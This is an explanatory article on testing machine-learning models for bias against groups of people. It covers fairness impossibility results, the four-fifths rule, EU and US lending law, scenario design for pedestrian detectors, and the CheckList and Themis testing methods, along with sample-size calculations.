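
They proved that a model can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The argument is short. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate. If x is the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

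y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p).

When a model's scores are calibrated within each group, a fraction s of the people who receive any score s are qualified. If qualified people in a group score x on average and unqualified people score y, calibration implies that y/(1 − x) equals the ratio of qualified to unqualified people in that group. If x and y are the same for both groups, the groups must therefore have the same base rate of qualified people. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. For example, if 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, and x is 0.7 in both, unqualified people average 0.3 in group A but 0.075 in group B.

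These results apply to exact equality, so allowing a tolerance helps when base rates are close. If 22% of group A were qualified instead of 50%, with the same error rates, precision would be 69% against 67% and the impact ratio would be 0.94. A model could then pass all of these requirements at a tolerance of 5 points. When base rates are far apart, the team has to choose which requirement to use, and the best guide is usually who each error harms. False negatives harm qualified applicants, while false positives harm people wrongly accused of fraud. Amsterdam had to weigh the harm of false accusations, among other things, when it chose a measure for its welfare model.

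### Equality by making someone worse off

A developer can always close a performance gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better. Suppose a model fails to recommend 30% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. If the developer makes it reject two in nine of the qualified men it would have recommended, both rates will be 30%. The model will then pass a test for equal rates, although no woman is better off.

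Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many methods for making models fair achieve equality by lowering performance for the group that was doing better. This is a form of what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. A developer acting in good faith can also equalize performance this way. For example, the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed for reaching equalized odds adjusts a finished model's decisions, sometimes at random, and can't make the model any better at telling qualified people from unqualified ones.

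One reply is that levelling down is less pointless when places are scarce. If an employer has 24 interview slots, rejecting a man frees a slot that may go to a woman. This argument works for hiring but not for a skin-cancer check, where missing one patient's cancer doesn't help another patient.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend the more general remedy, which is to add a floor. If the requirement also states that the model may miss at most 15% of qualified people in any group, the original model fails because it misses too many qualified women, and the levelled-down model fails because it misses too many qualified people in every group. Developers then have to improve the model for women, perhaps by collecting more data about them. A floor alone is too lax, since a model that missed 15% of qualified women and 1% of qualified men would pass. It seems best to require both a floor and a tolerance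 and, if a new model is replacing an old one, to require that no group's error rate gets worse.

Some people would keep the comparison even where nobody gains from closing the gap, because they think an institution owes its clients equal treatment for its own sake. Testing won't resolve that moral disagreement, but people on either side can agree on what the model has to do if the requirement has both parts.

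### Where the numbers come from

The most famous tolerance is the American four-fifths rule. Under the *Uniform Guidelines*, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact. An advisory panel to California's employment commission had published the same figure in 1972. The threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate and is not derived from statistical theory.

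The guidelines pair the ratio with a significance test because either one can mislead. A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above four-fifths may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. American courts have often looked for a difference of about two or three standard deviations.

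| Selected from one group | Selected from the other | Impact ratio | Standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 45 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0.53 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 4.2 |

The first result fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The last passes comfortably, but chance is not a plausible explanation for its gap, which amounts to 300 people. The middle row, which shows groups A and B from the earlier example, fails both tests. So investigators would have reason to look at an employer using this model even though its error rates are equal, and the employer would then have to show that the screening relates to the job.

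Developers sometimes copy the 0.8 minimum ratio into requirements about error rates, where it makes little sense. The agencies chose it for selection rates, and a model with a true positive rate of 95% for one group and 76% for another would just meet it.

For biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other traits, the reference is ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard from 2024. It covers how testers should assign people to demographic groups, estimate how performance varies between those groups and report the results. But it doesn't set a limit on the variation, so the buyer has to set one.

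Choosing a measure is difficult in biometrics because false matches, where a system takes two people for the same person, can be so rare that the best group's rate is almost zero. The ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's then becomes very large and unstable. Patrick Grother of the US standards institute NIST discussed alternatives in *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (2022), including dividing the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. If three groups have false match rates of 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.4%, the geometric mean is about 0.16% and the ratio is about 2.5. A buyer could require this ratio to stay below 2, but would have to justify that limit.

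### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to making requirement-based testing a legal duty for the uses it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires makers to test such systems before they go on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so the pass mark has to exist before the result. The article doesn't specify a metric or a threshold. Makers must judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

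Article 10 requires makers to examine their data sets, including those for testing, for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* page, the data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. It would be hard to comply without enough test cases from each group, which is most of what stratified evaluation needs. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and makers must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

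None of these three duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Annex III matters most for bias. It includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. A hiring model on the market before the deadline need not meet the duties until its maker significantly changes the design.

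In the meantime, the omnibus made it easier to test for bias by ethnicity or disability. Comparing error rates between such groups requires knowing who belongs to each, and European privacy law restricts the use of this sensitive data. A new Article 4a lets makers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. They must keep it secure, not pass it on, and delete it afterwards. The article extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to makers and users of other AI systems, but doesn't require those companies to look for bias. Sex and age don't count as sensitive data, so comparing women with men never needed this exemption.

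European makers do not yet have an official number to meet. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one such standard, on quality management.

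### What American lenders do without an official number

American lenders have similarly had a legal duty not to discriminate, but no prescribed test, for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how this works in practice. It is the first study of its kind, and probably the best available evidence of how companies handle a bias requirement over the long run. However, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, spoke to nobody from a small lender or a state regulator, and relied on what people were willing to tell them about legally sensitive work.

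Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. The work usually starts with triage, which assigns more testing to models that affect customers more directly. Reviewers then go through the model's features, which some lenders sort into green, yellow and red lists. Green features have a clear link to creditworthiness, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones are barred from models. Reviewers also check whether any feature is correlated closely enough with race or another protected trait to act as a proxy for it.

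The riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set interest rates, also get a statistical test for disparate impact. Interviewees named three main measures:

- The adverse impact ratio, which is the impact ratio applied to approvals.
- The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Averages of 0.60 and 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2 give 0.25.
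- Marginal effects, which estimate how much a person's group changes the chance of approval.

All three compare outcomes rather than errors, so they are closer to equal selection rates than to equalized odds. One lender instead checked whether its model's predicted default rates for Black and white borrowers matched their past default rates, and considered the risk low if they did. This is a rough check of calibration, and a model can pass it while rejecting Black applicants far more often than white applicants.

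Except in mortgage lending, lenders mostly don't know their customers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, described in a paper. Tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects several other traits. One engineer said lenders had little interest in adding more because regulators seemed satisfied.

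Regulators never said how large a gap was too large. Several interviewees wanted them to name a figure, and one said that hardly any two institutions test in the same way. Black and colleagues found that some lenders used the freedom this left them to try better methods. Another lender often skipped statistical tests on ordinary credit models, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change if a model failed.

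#### After a model fails

When a model shows too large a gap, many lenders look for a less discriminatory one that performs about as well. Such a model often exists, since models with equal accuracy can differ in bias, but whether lenders find it depends on how thoroughly they search. They usually remove one feature at a time, retrain, and see whether the gap shrinks. Several interviewees thought this method no longer works for complex models. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and pick the one with the smallest gap among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

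The allowance for lost performance is also a tolerance, and lenders often set it at zero. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, because the original scored 0.50. The same interviewee pointed out that companies let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. It is hard to see why a loss that doesn't matter for the bank's safety should rule out an alternative model.

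A lender may find a good alternative model and still not use it, because the fair lending team only advises the business executives who make the decision. According to one engineer, company policy lets an executive conclude that the fairer model is not worth its cost and launch the original, accepting the legal risk. Lenders then typically write a memo that justifies the gap on business grounds. This may well be lawful, because a lender can defend a disparate impact by showing a legitimate business need. But it means that a model can fail the test and still be launched.

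Fear of a different lawsuit, one for intentional discrimination, also makes the search harder. Many lenders believe that using race data while building a model could count as intentional discrimination, so they keep those data with a separate team. At some companies the modellers cannot see the bias test results and learn only that they have to change something. One lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, because 150 runs could in effect reveal the demographic data.

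Examiners from the regulators visit lenders routinely, without waiting for a complaint, and several interviewees said they worried more about these visits than about lawsuits. In employment, by contrast, the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. Black and colleagues conclude that routine supervision has been the main reason lenders test, and they note that recent proposals for regulating AI almost never include such supervision.

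#### The 2026 rule on lending

That force has weakened since the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which puts the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into practice. The rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. It replaced a passage dating from 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change. The CFPB argues that the Act does not authorise liability for effects alone. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a report to Congress that spring in which the bureau said it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and looked for direct evidence of intent.

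If the interviewees were right about what motivates lenders, many will now test less, though nobody has yet published a study of what lenders did after the rule. Much depends on the courts. Black and colleagues point out that a regulation cannot settle what the Act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether judges will accept the bureau's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to stop the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second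 suit against the rule.

States can also keep the duty in force. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the mortgage industry asked a federal court in September to strike it down. The lenders argue that the rule pushes them to consider race in their decisions. For now, mortgage lenders in New Jersey still have reason to calculate impact ratios, even though CFPB examiners no longer ask about them.

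## How are scenarios and test cases derived from a requirement?

A requirement sets the standard a model must meet, but testers still have to choose which cases to measure it on. A lender can use past applicants. Engineers building a car that brakes for pedestrians can't rely on encountering every kind of person in every kind of light on the road, so they derive the cases from the requirement. For example, a requirement might state, "In all conditions in which the car may drive, the camera system's miss rate for any group of pedestrians may be at most 5 percentage points above its rate for any other group." Most of the work in deriving cases from this requirement is specifying what "all conditions" includes.

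### From conditions to scenarios

Engineers first list the conditions in which the system has to work, such as road types, weather and time of day. Carmakers call this list the operational design domain. The engineers then pick the conditions that might affect performance and divide each into a few ranges within which they expect the system to behave alike. For example, they might divide distance into under 25 metres, 25 to 50 metres, and over 50 metres. They do the same for the characteristics of the people the system will meet. A scenario is one combination of people and conditions, such as a child with dark skin 40 metres ahead at dusk.

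Three skin tones, two ages, three light levels and three distances give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 scenarios. That is manageable, but adding four kinds of weather and three car speeds would make it 648, and each scenario needs many photographs or simulator runs because a single picture can't give a miss rate. Testers therefore often settle for covering every pair of values at least once. Here nine scenarios are enough:

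| Scenario | Skin tone | Light | Distance | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Day | Near | Adult |
| 2 | Light | Dusk | Middle | Adult |
| 3 | Light | Night | Far | Child |
| 4 | Medium | Day | Middle | Child |
| 5 | Medium | Dusk | Far | Adult |
| 6 | Medium | Night | Near | Adult |
| 7 | Dark | Day | Far | Adult |
| 8 | Dark | Dusk | Near | Child |
| 9 | Dark | Night | Middle | Adult |

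Each scenario covers six pairs, which lets nine scenarios cover all 45. Scenario 8, for example, covers dark skin at dusk, dark skin nearby, a child at dusk and three other pairs. Nine is the minimum because skin tone and light level alone make nine pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them.

The saving depends on the assumption that failures come from one condition or from two together. Suppose the detector fails only when darkness, low contrast and small figures combine, so that it misses people with dark skin at night at long range. Scenario 9 has a person with dark skin at night at middle distance, scenario 7 has one with dark skin by day at long range, and scenario 3 has one with light skin at night at long range. The detector passes all nine scenarios because none combines all three conditions. Covering every combination of three values would catch the fault, but it takes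 27 scenarios, half of the full set.

Covering pairs also makes it hard to compare groups under one condition. At night, the person with dark skin is an adult at middle distance, while the person with light skin is a child far away. If the detector misses only the child, the tester can't tell whether skin tone, age or distance was responsible. To compare groups at night, a tester has to run every group through the same night scenarios.

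### A braking system from requirement to result

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents the whole chain from requirement to test result for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that Swedish companies and researchers built to run only in a driving simulator. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a workshop on hazards, the team identified two dangerous ways the system could violate this requirement: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something harmless such as a traffic cone. The team then wrote numerical requirements, such as that the camera system may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Another requirement, that it identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, has no number and came up only when reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the draft.

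To keep the operating conditions simple, the SMIRK team limited them to rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. No test could therefore reveal a failure at night. The simulator's catalogue of people had only three women, four men and one boy, so the team could look at sex and age but not at skin tone.

To test the complete braking system, SMIRK, Borg and colleagues varied six things: the pedestrian figure, its starting position, its distance from the car, its speed, its walking direction, and the car's speed. These give 2,430 combinations, which a pairing tool reduced to 25. Six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, so the 25 scenarios can't cover every pair, although Borg and colleagues say they do. In the published list, only one figure, a woman in business clothes, walks straight towards the car, so the child is never tested in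 that direction. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

Engineers who had not developed the model tested its pedestrian recognition separately, on about 209,000 simulated images that had played no part in training. They reported results for slices of the data, such as running pedestrians, women and children. SMIRK has two stages that matter here. A detector looks for pedestrians, and then an anomaly filter rejects images that look too unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for cones. The miss rates below follow from the published counts:

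| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed once the filter is added |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Nearly all the children SMIRK missed were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range that the requirements cover. Within 80 metres, it missed about 0.6% of the children.

The man's result is more worrying. The filter raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600. Across all the figures, every extra miss the filter caused was within 50 metres, and the man accounts for 92% of them. The overall miss rate at that range was still only 3.2%, below the 7% limit, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. But each figure went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the images at that range show the man, and his miss rate there works out at between 8% and 9%. SMIRK would have failed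 if the limit had applied to each group separately.

This still isn't evidence of bias against men, because the "male" slice consists of one figure, a construction worker, while the men in the training data wore casual or business clothes. The filter may well have reacted to his outfit. With only one man in the slice, the test can't separate the effect of sex from that of clothing, however many images the simulator makes of him.

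### Pedestrian detectors on real streets

Photographs of real streets contain far more varied people, though the tester has to take the conditions as they come. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight publicly available detectors on 8,311 such photographs from four driving data sets. Two people independently labelled pedestrians as male or female and as child or adult, and a third settled disagreements. Skin-tone labels already existed for one of the data sets, from the United States. The researchers then measured each detector's miss rate for every group. These are averages over the eight detectors:

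| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. One of the best detectors missed 5% of adults but 26% of children.

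Testers combine groups of people with conditions such as night because pooled results can hide a gap between groups. Over all images, the gap between women and men is 1.2 points, which is not statistically significant, and by day it is close to zero. At night it grows to 3.4 points, and six of the eight detectors miss significantly more women than men. Under the 5-point tolerance in the requirement above, all eight detectors would pass on sex if the tester pooled all the images, but two would fail if the tester checked night images separately. All eight would fail on age either way.

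On average, the detectors missed people with lighter skin slightly more often than people with darker skin. This gap widened to 3.2 points at night but was not significant there. Over all images, three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians significantly more often. These results don't rule out a failure at long range at night, because Li and colleagues did not break them down by distance.

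Children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, and small figures are harder to detect, which may also explain part of the gap for children. Comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels would show how much of the gap remains. Although an undetected child is in the same danger whatever the cause, an engineer would fix a problem with small figures differently from a shortage of children in the training data.

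The finding on rain is much weaker. The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as without it (21.3 points), but three of the four detectors built specifically for pedestrians no longer showed a significant gap in rainy images, which Li and colleagues interpreted as a marginal improvement in fairness. Every published miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with a sample of 20 children. A significance test can easily fail to detect a large gap in a sample that small. The whole study had 591 labelled children and 19,524 labelled adults.

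### A grid of tests for language

Light and distance have no obvious counterpart for a system that reads text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses capabilities, the things any language system should be able to do. Its method, CheckList, is borrowed from software testing and arranges tests in a grid with capabilities as the rows. The suggested rows include vocabulary, typing errors, names, negation, the order of events, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and fairness. The columns are three types of test, and the tester tries to fill each cell.

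| Type of test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure | Example about groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple inputs with obvious answers | A wrong answer | "I am a black woman" should count as neutral |
| Invariance | Changes something irrelevant in an input | A changed answer | A complaint should be equally negative if its author's name changes |
| Directional expectation | Changes something that should push the answer one way | A move in the wrong direction | Adding three years' experience to a woman's CV should not lower her score |

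The last example is invented, because none of the paper's directional tests concerns groups of people. One, for example, adds "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline and checks that the model doesn't rate the tweet more positively. For a hiring model, a tester could also require that extra experience raise a woman's score as much as a man's.

Templates turn one idea into many test cases. For example, the template "I am a {group} {noun}" produces 200 sentences from 20 words for groups and 10 nouns. The software that accompanies CheckList also uses a language model to suggest words for the gaps, and the tester keeps the ones that fit.

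Invariance tests need no labels, as with the CVs of John and Joan, so the tester can use any real complaints without deciding how negative each one is. The model scores the original text and a copy with a different name, and the test fails if the scores differ by more than a small tolerance. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and used it on ordinary programs long before it was applied to machine-learning models.

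Invariance tests can't replace a check for correct answers, because a model that calls every text neutral never changes its answer and so passes all of them. The tester also has to be sure that the change to the text is irrelevant. Replacing "Hillary Clinton" with another name in a political question, for example, changes what the question is about.

### What the tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and on versions of two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. These systems date from 2019 or early 2020 and have since been replaced by much more capable ones, but the results are still useful as evidence about the method.

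Changing a person's name in tweets about airlines changed the classification in 2.4% of cases for Microsoft's service, 9.1% for Amazon's and 15.1% for Google's. This shows that the services were sensitive to names, but not that they were biased against a group. The published examples replace Sharon with Erin and Jon with Sean. A test for bias would instead swap names typical of different groups and check whether the score tends to move in the same direction, as researchers have since done with chatbots.

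The commercial services passed the tests that used simple sentences about identity. BERT, trained further on film reviews, always rated these sentences negative when the group named was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive when it was Asian or straight. Because its training used only positive and negative labels, BERT was bound to handle neutral sentences badly, but that doesn't explain why its errors differed by group.

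The clearest bias appeared in a test of reading comprehension. Another version of BERT read texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and then answered the question "Who is a doctor?" It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the woman in 60.5% of cases and the man in 4.0%. The model was poor at negation in general, and its errors mostly followed the stereotype. It had scored about 93 out of 100 on the usual measure for ordinary held-out questions.

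#### Does the grid help testers find more?

In one of two studies with people, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the commercial service, which the team already tested heavily. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, implemented about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. But the researchers don't report how many, and they had no comparison group, so the team might have found bugs through five hours of concentrated attention without any grid.

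In the other study, eighteen people with experience of language systems spent two hours, including instructions, testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six got no help and served as the comparison group, six got the list of capabilities, and six got both the list and the templates. All eighteen wrote only minimum functionality tests.

| Average per person | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
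|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. Templates increased the number of cases about fortyfold, but participants found less than one additional bug each on average. With six people in a group, that difference could easily be chance. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, but a newcomer who rated them again reached nearly the same totals.

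For bias, the most telling detail is what the people without help left out. They tested typing errors, vocabulary, synonyms and a little grammar, and none of them tested fairness. The people who had the list covered all its capabilities. So a written prompt can get testers to look for bias when they otherwise wouldn't. The study doesn't show how much bias they then found, and a fixed list gives no help with a capability that isn't on it. (Some methods instead let each failure suggest the next test.)

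### Letting a program search for discrimination

A tester who writes cases by hand can try only a few combinations of traits. *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes Themis, a program that automates the work by applying the idea behind invariance tests to randomly generated people.

The tester gives Themis the software to be tested, a list of the features it accepts with their possible values, and the traits to examine. Themis then works as follows:

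1. It makes up a person by choosing a value for every feature at random, and runs the software.
2. It creates copies that differ only in the traits under examination, and runs the software on those until a decision changes or no copies are left.
3. If any decision changed, it counts the person as a case of discrimination.
4. It repeats this until the estimated share of such people is precise enough.

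For the last step, Themis uses the standard formula for a poll's margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), where p is the share so far, r is the number of people tried and z depends on the desired confidence. For 99% confidence and a margin of 5 points, Themis needs about 660 random people in the worst case. The resulting share is the causal discrimination score.

Comparing selection rates can miss discrimination that the causal score detects. Suppose a lender's software approves married women and unmarried men and rejects everyone else. If half of each sex is married, it approves 50% of women and 50% of men. But changing only an applicant's sex reverses every decision, so the causal score is 100%.

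Themis can also search for combinations of traits that nobody thought to examine. Thirteen features have 8,191 possible combinations, but Themis can skip most of them. If changing race alone reverses a person's decision, that person also counts toward the score for race and sex together, because Themis can leave sex unchanged. Adding traits therefore never lowers the score, and once a set's score exceeds the tester's limit, Themis need not test any larger set that contains it. In the experiments, this reduced the number of tests for the causal score by a factor of 1.2 to 735.

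#### What Themis found

The researchers tested 20 classifiers that predicted income from American census data or credit risk from German bank data. Developers had designed twelve of them to avoid discrimination by race or sex. One of these, a decision tree trained on census data to be fair by sex, selected men and women at almost equal rates, 0.5 percentage points apart. But changing only a person's sex reversed its decision 11% of the time, and changing only race did so 38% of the time.

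Scores were higher for larger sets of traits. For the same decision tree, at least one change to the combination of sex, race and marital status reversed the decision for 77.2% of the people Themis generated. Another classifier, with no protection against bias, scored 0.05% for race alone but 98.1% for race and country of birth together.

These figures sound worse than they are, because a person counts if even one copy gets a different decision. The score therefore rises with the number of copies. If a form lists 40 countries and 5 races, each person has 199 alternative versions. A score of 98.1% means that some combination of race and country would change the decision for almost everyone, not that the software treats 98.1% of people worse because of their origins. Themis also generated the people it tested, so the scores don't describe a real population, although Zhang and colleagues summarise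 the 77.2% as a share of the individuals in the data sets.

Themis tries people at random, which is slow when failures are rare. Later tools search more deliberately. Aequitas (2018) makes small changes to the other features of each person who fails, because similar people often fail too. ADF (2020) uses the internal workings of a neural network to move made-up people towards the boundary where decisions change. These tools find more failures, but because they don't pick people at random, the share that fail doesn't measure how common the problem is.

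### The trouble with changing one trait

A program that creates test cases by changing a single trait can produce people who could hardly exist. Changing only an applicant's age from 50 to 22, for example, produces a 22-year-old with 25 years' experience. Random generation makes this worse because it ignores which features tend to occur together. A decision that changes only for such people may never harm anyone.

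Proxies are a more serious problem. Suppose a hiring model receives no information about sex and rejects everyone with a career break, and that 30% of women and 5% of men have had one. It selects the other 70% of women and 95% of men, an impact ratio of 0.74. Themis can't change a trait that isn't among the inputs. Even if sex were an input, changing it would leave the career break in place, and the score would be zero. Galhotra and colleagues mention a real case from 2016, when software Amazon used to decide where in the United States to offer free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods, although race was not one of its inputs.

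One argument for testing with unrealistic people is that if changing only race reverses a decision, the software depends on race, and a test limited to realistic people might miss that. This seems right for proving that a dependence exists, much as a payroll tester might enter an absurd number of hours to expose a fault. But such tests are a poor guide to how many people the fault affects.

Galhotra and colleagues also let the tester compute the causal score or the gap in selection rates on a realistic set of people instead of random ones. The gap in selection rates would immediately reveal the bias in the career-break model. They did not try a realistic set in their experiments, and the reliability of the result depends on how well the tester's sample represents real applicants.

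Another approach is to change the protected trait and also the features it influences. Chen and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness, as distinct from causal fairness, where only the protected trait changes. In a counterfactual test, a tester who changes a woman to a man might also remove a career break that she would not have taken as a man. This makes the person more believable and lets the test catch proxies. But the tester has to know which features depend on sex and by how much, and people will disagree about that, for example about whether she would have chosen the same degree.

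*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) offers a simpler compromise. The auditor lists the protected traits and their known proxies, sets them all to the advantaged group's values, and scores the applicant again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, a human reviews the decision. On census data, reviewing the top 5% of decisions in Barach's ranking found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% when reviewers chose by group membership.

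That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Barach counts applicants as harmed if the same rescoring reverses their rejection, so the ranking is partly judged against its own definition. The experiment also hardly tested proxies, since the features Barach reset were sex, race and a marker for being over 40. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio but left it below four-fifths, because features Barach had classed as merit, such as education and working hours, still carried information about the protected traits. Barach acknowledges that the audit misses any proxy that isn't on the list. Comparing selection rates among real applicants avoids this particular weakness, because it reveals a gap even if nobody has guessed which feature causes it.

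## How many people from each group must a test include?

A comparison between groups can reveal a gap only if the test includes enough people from each. Suppose a model errs on 5% of men and 8% of women. To work out how many of each to test, the tester first chooses a significance level and a power. The significance level, usually 5%, is how often the test may raise a false alarm when the true rates are equal. The power, usually 80%, is how often the test should detect the gap if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is then about

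n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 5% and 8%, that is 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055 people per group. The same formula gives the lowest error rate that a test of a given size can reliably tell apart from 5%:

| People in each group | Lowest rate the test can tell from 5% |
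|---|---|
| 30 | 31% (a rough figure) |
| 100 | 17% |
| 300 | 11% |
| 1,055 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 5.9% |

A team that tests 100 women and 100 men will usually miss an error rate that is twice as high for women. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) reports the effect of group size in an auditing procedure run on synthetic patient data. The size of a gap between groups predicted only moderately well how often it was statistically significant (a rank correlation of 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest one the test could have detected raised the correlation to 0.78.

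The 1,055 people must all be people the rate covers. A false negative rate covers only qualified applicants, so if a fifth of the women who apply are qualified, the test needs 5,275 women. Even a sizable data set can contain very few people who count toward the rate. One audit in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared true positive rates between two racial groups of diabetes patients using only 43 hospital stays from one group and 31 from the other.

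The cases also have to be independent. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a test of five commercial speech recognisers. The test used 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When they treated every clip as independent, the results suggested that particular combinations of race and sex mattered beyond the separate effects of each (p below 0.001). After they averaged each speaker's clips, the separate effects remained, but the evidence for an additional effect of the combinations disappeared.

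### Random and stratified samples

A plain random sample contains each group in proportion to its share of the population. To get 1,055 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population, a tester would need a random sample of about 52,750. Most of the other 51,695 people would add little to the comparison.

In a stratified sample, the tester decides how many people to take from each group and draws them at random within it. A test of two groups then needs only 2,110 people in total. This works only if the tester knows each person's group before paying for the expensive part of the test, which is often the labelling.

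The price is that the sample no longer resembles the population. Suppose the model errs on 8% of the small group and 5% of everyone else. The average error rate in the stratified sample is 6.5%, but the small group makes up half of that sample and only 2% of the population. To estimate overall accuracy, the tester has to weight each group's rate by its real share:

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 8% = 5.06%

The overall error rate is therefore 5.06% and the accuracy 94.94%. This estimate has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a random sample of the same size, because only half the people tested come from the majority. A team that cares about both figures can test more people from the majority.

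Stratified sampling makes it practical to include enough people from small groups, but the test can still become too large if there are many groups. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 intersectional groups. With 1,055 people in each, the test needs 42,200 people.

### Testing forty groups at once

If the model works equally well for all 40 groups, comparing each group with everyone else at the 5% significance level will still produce two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%.

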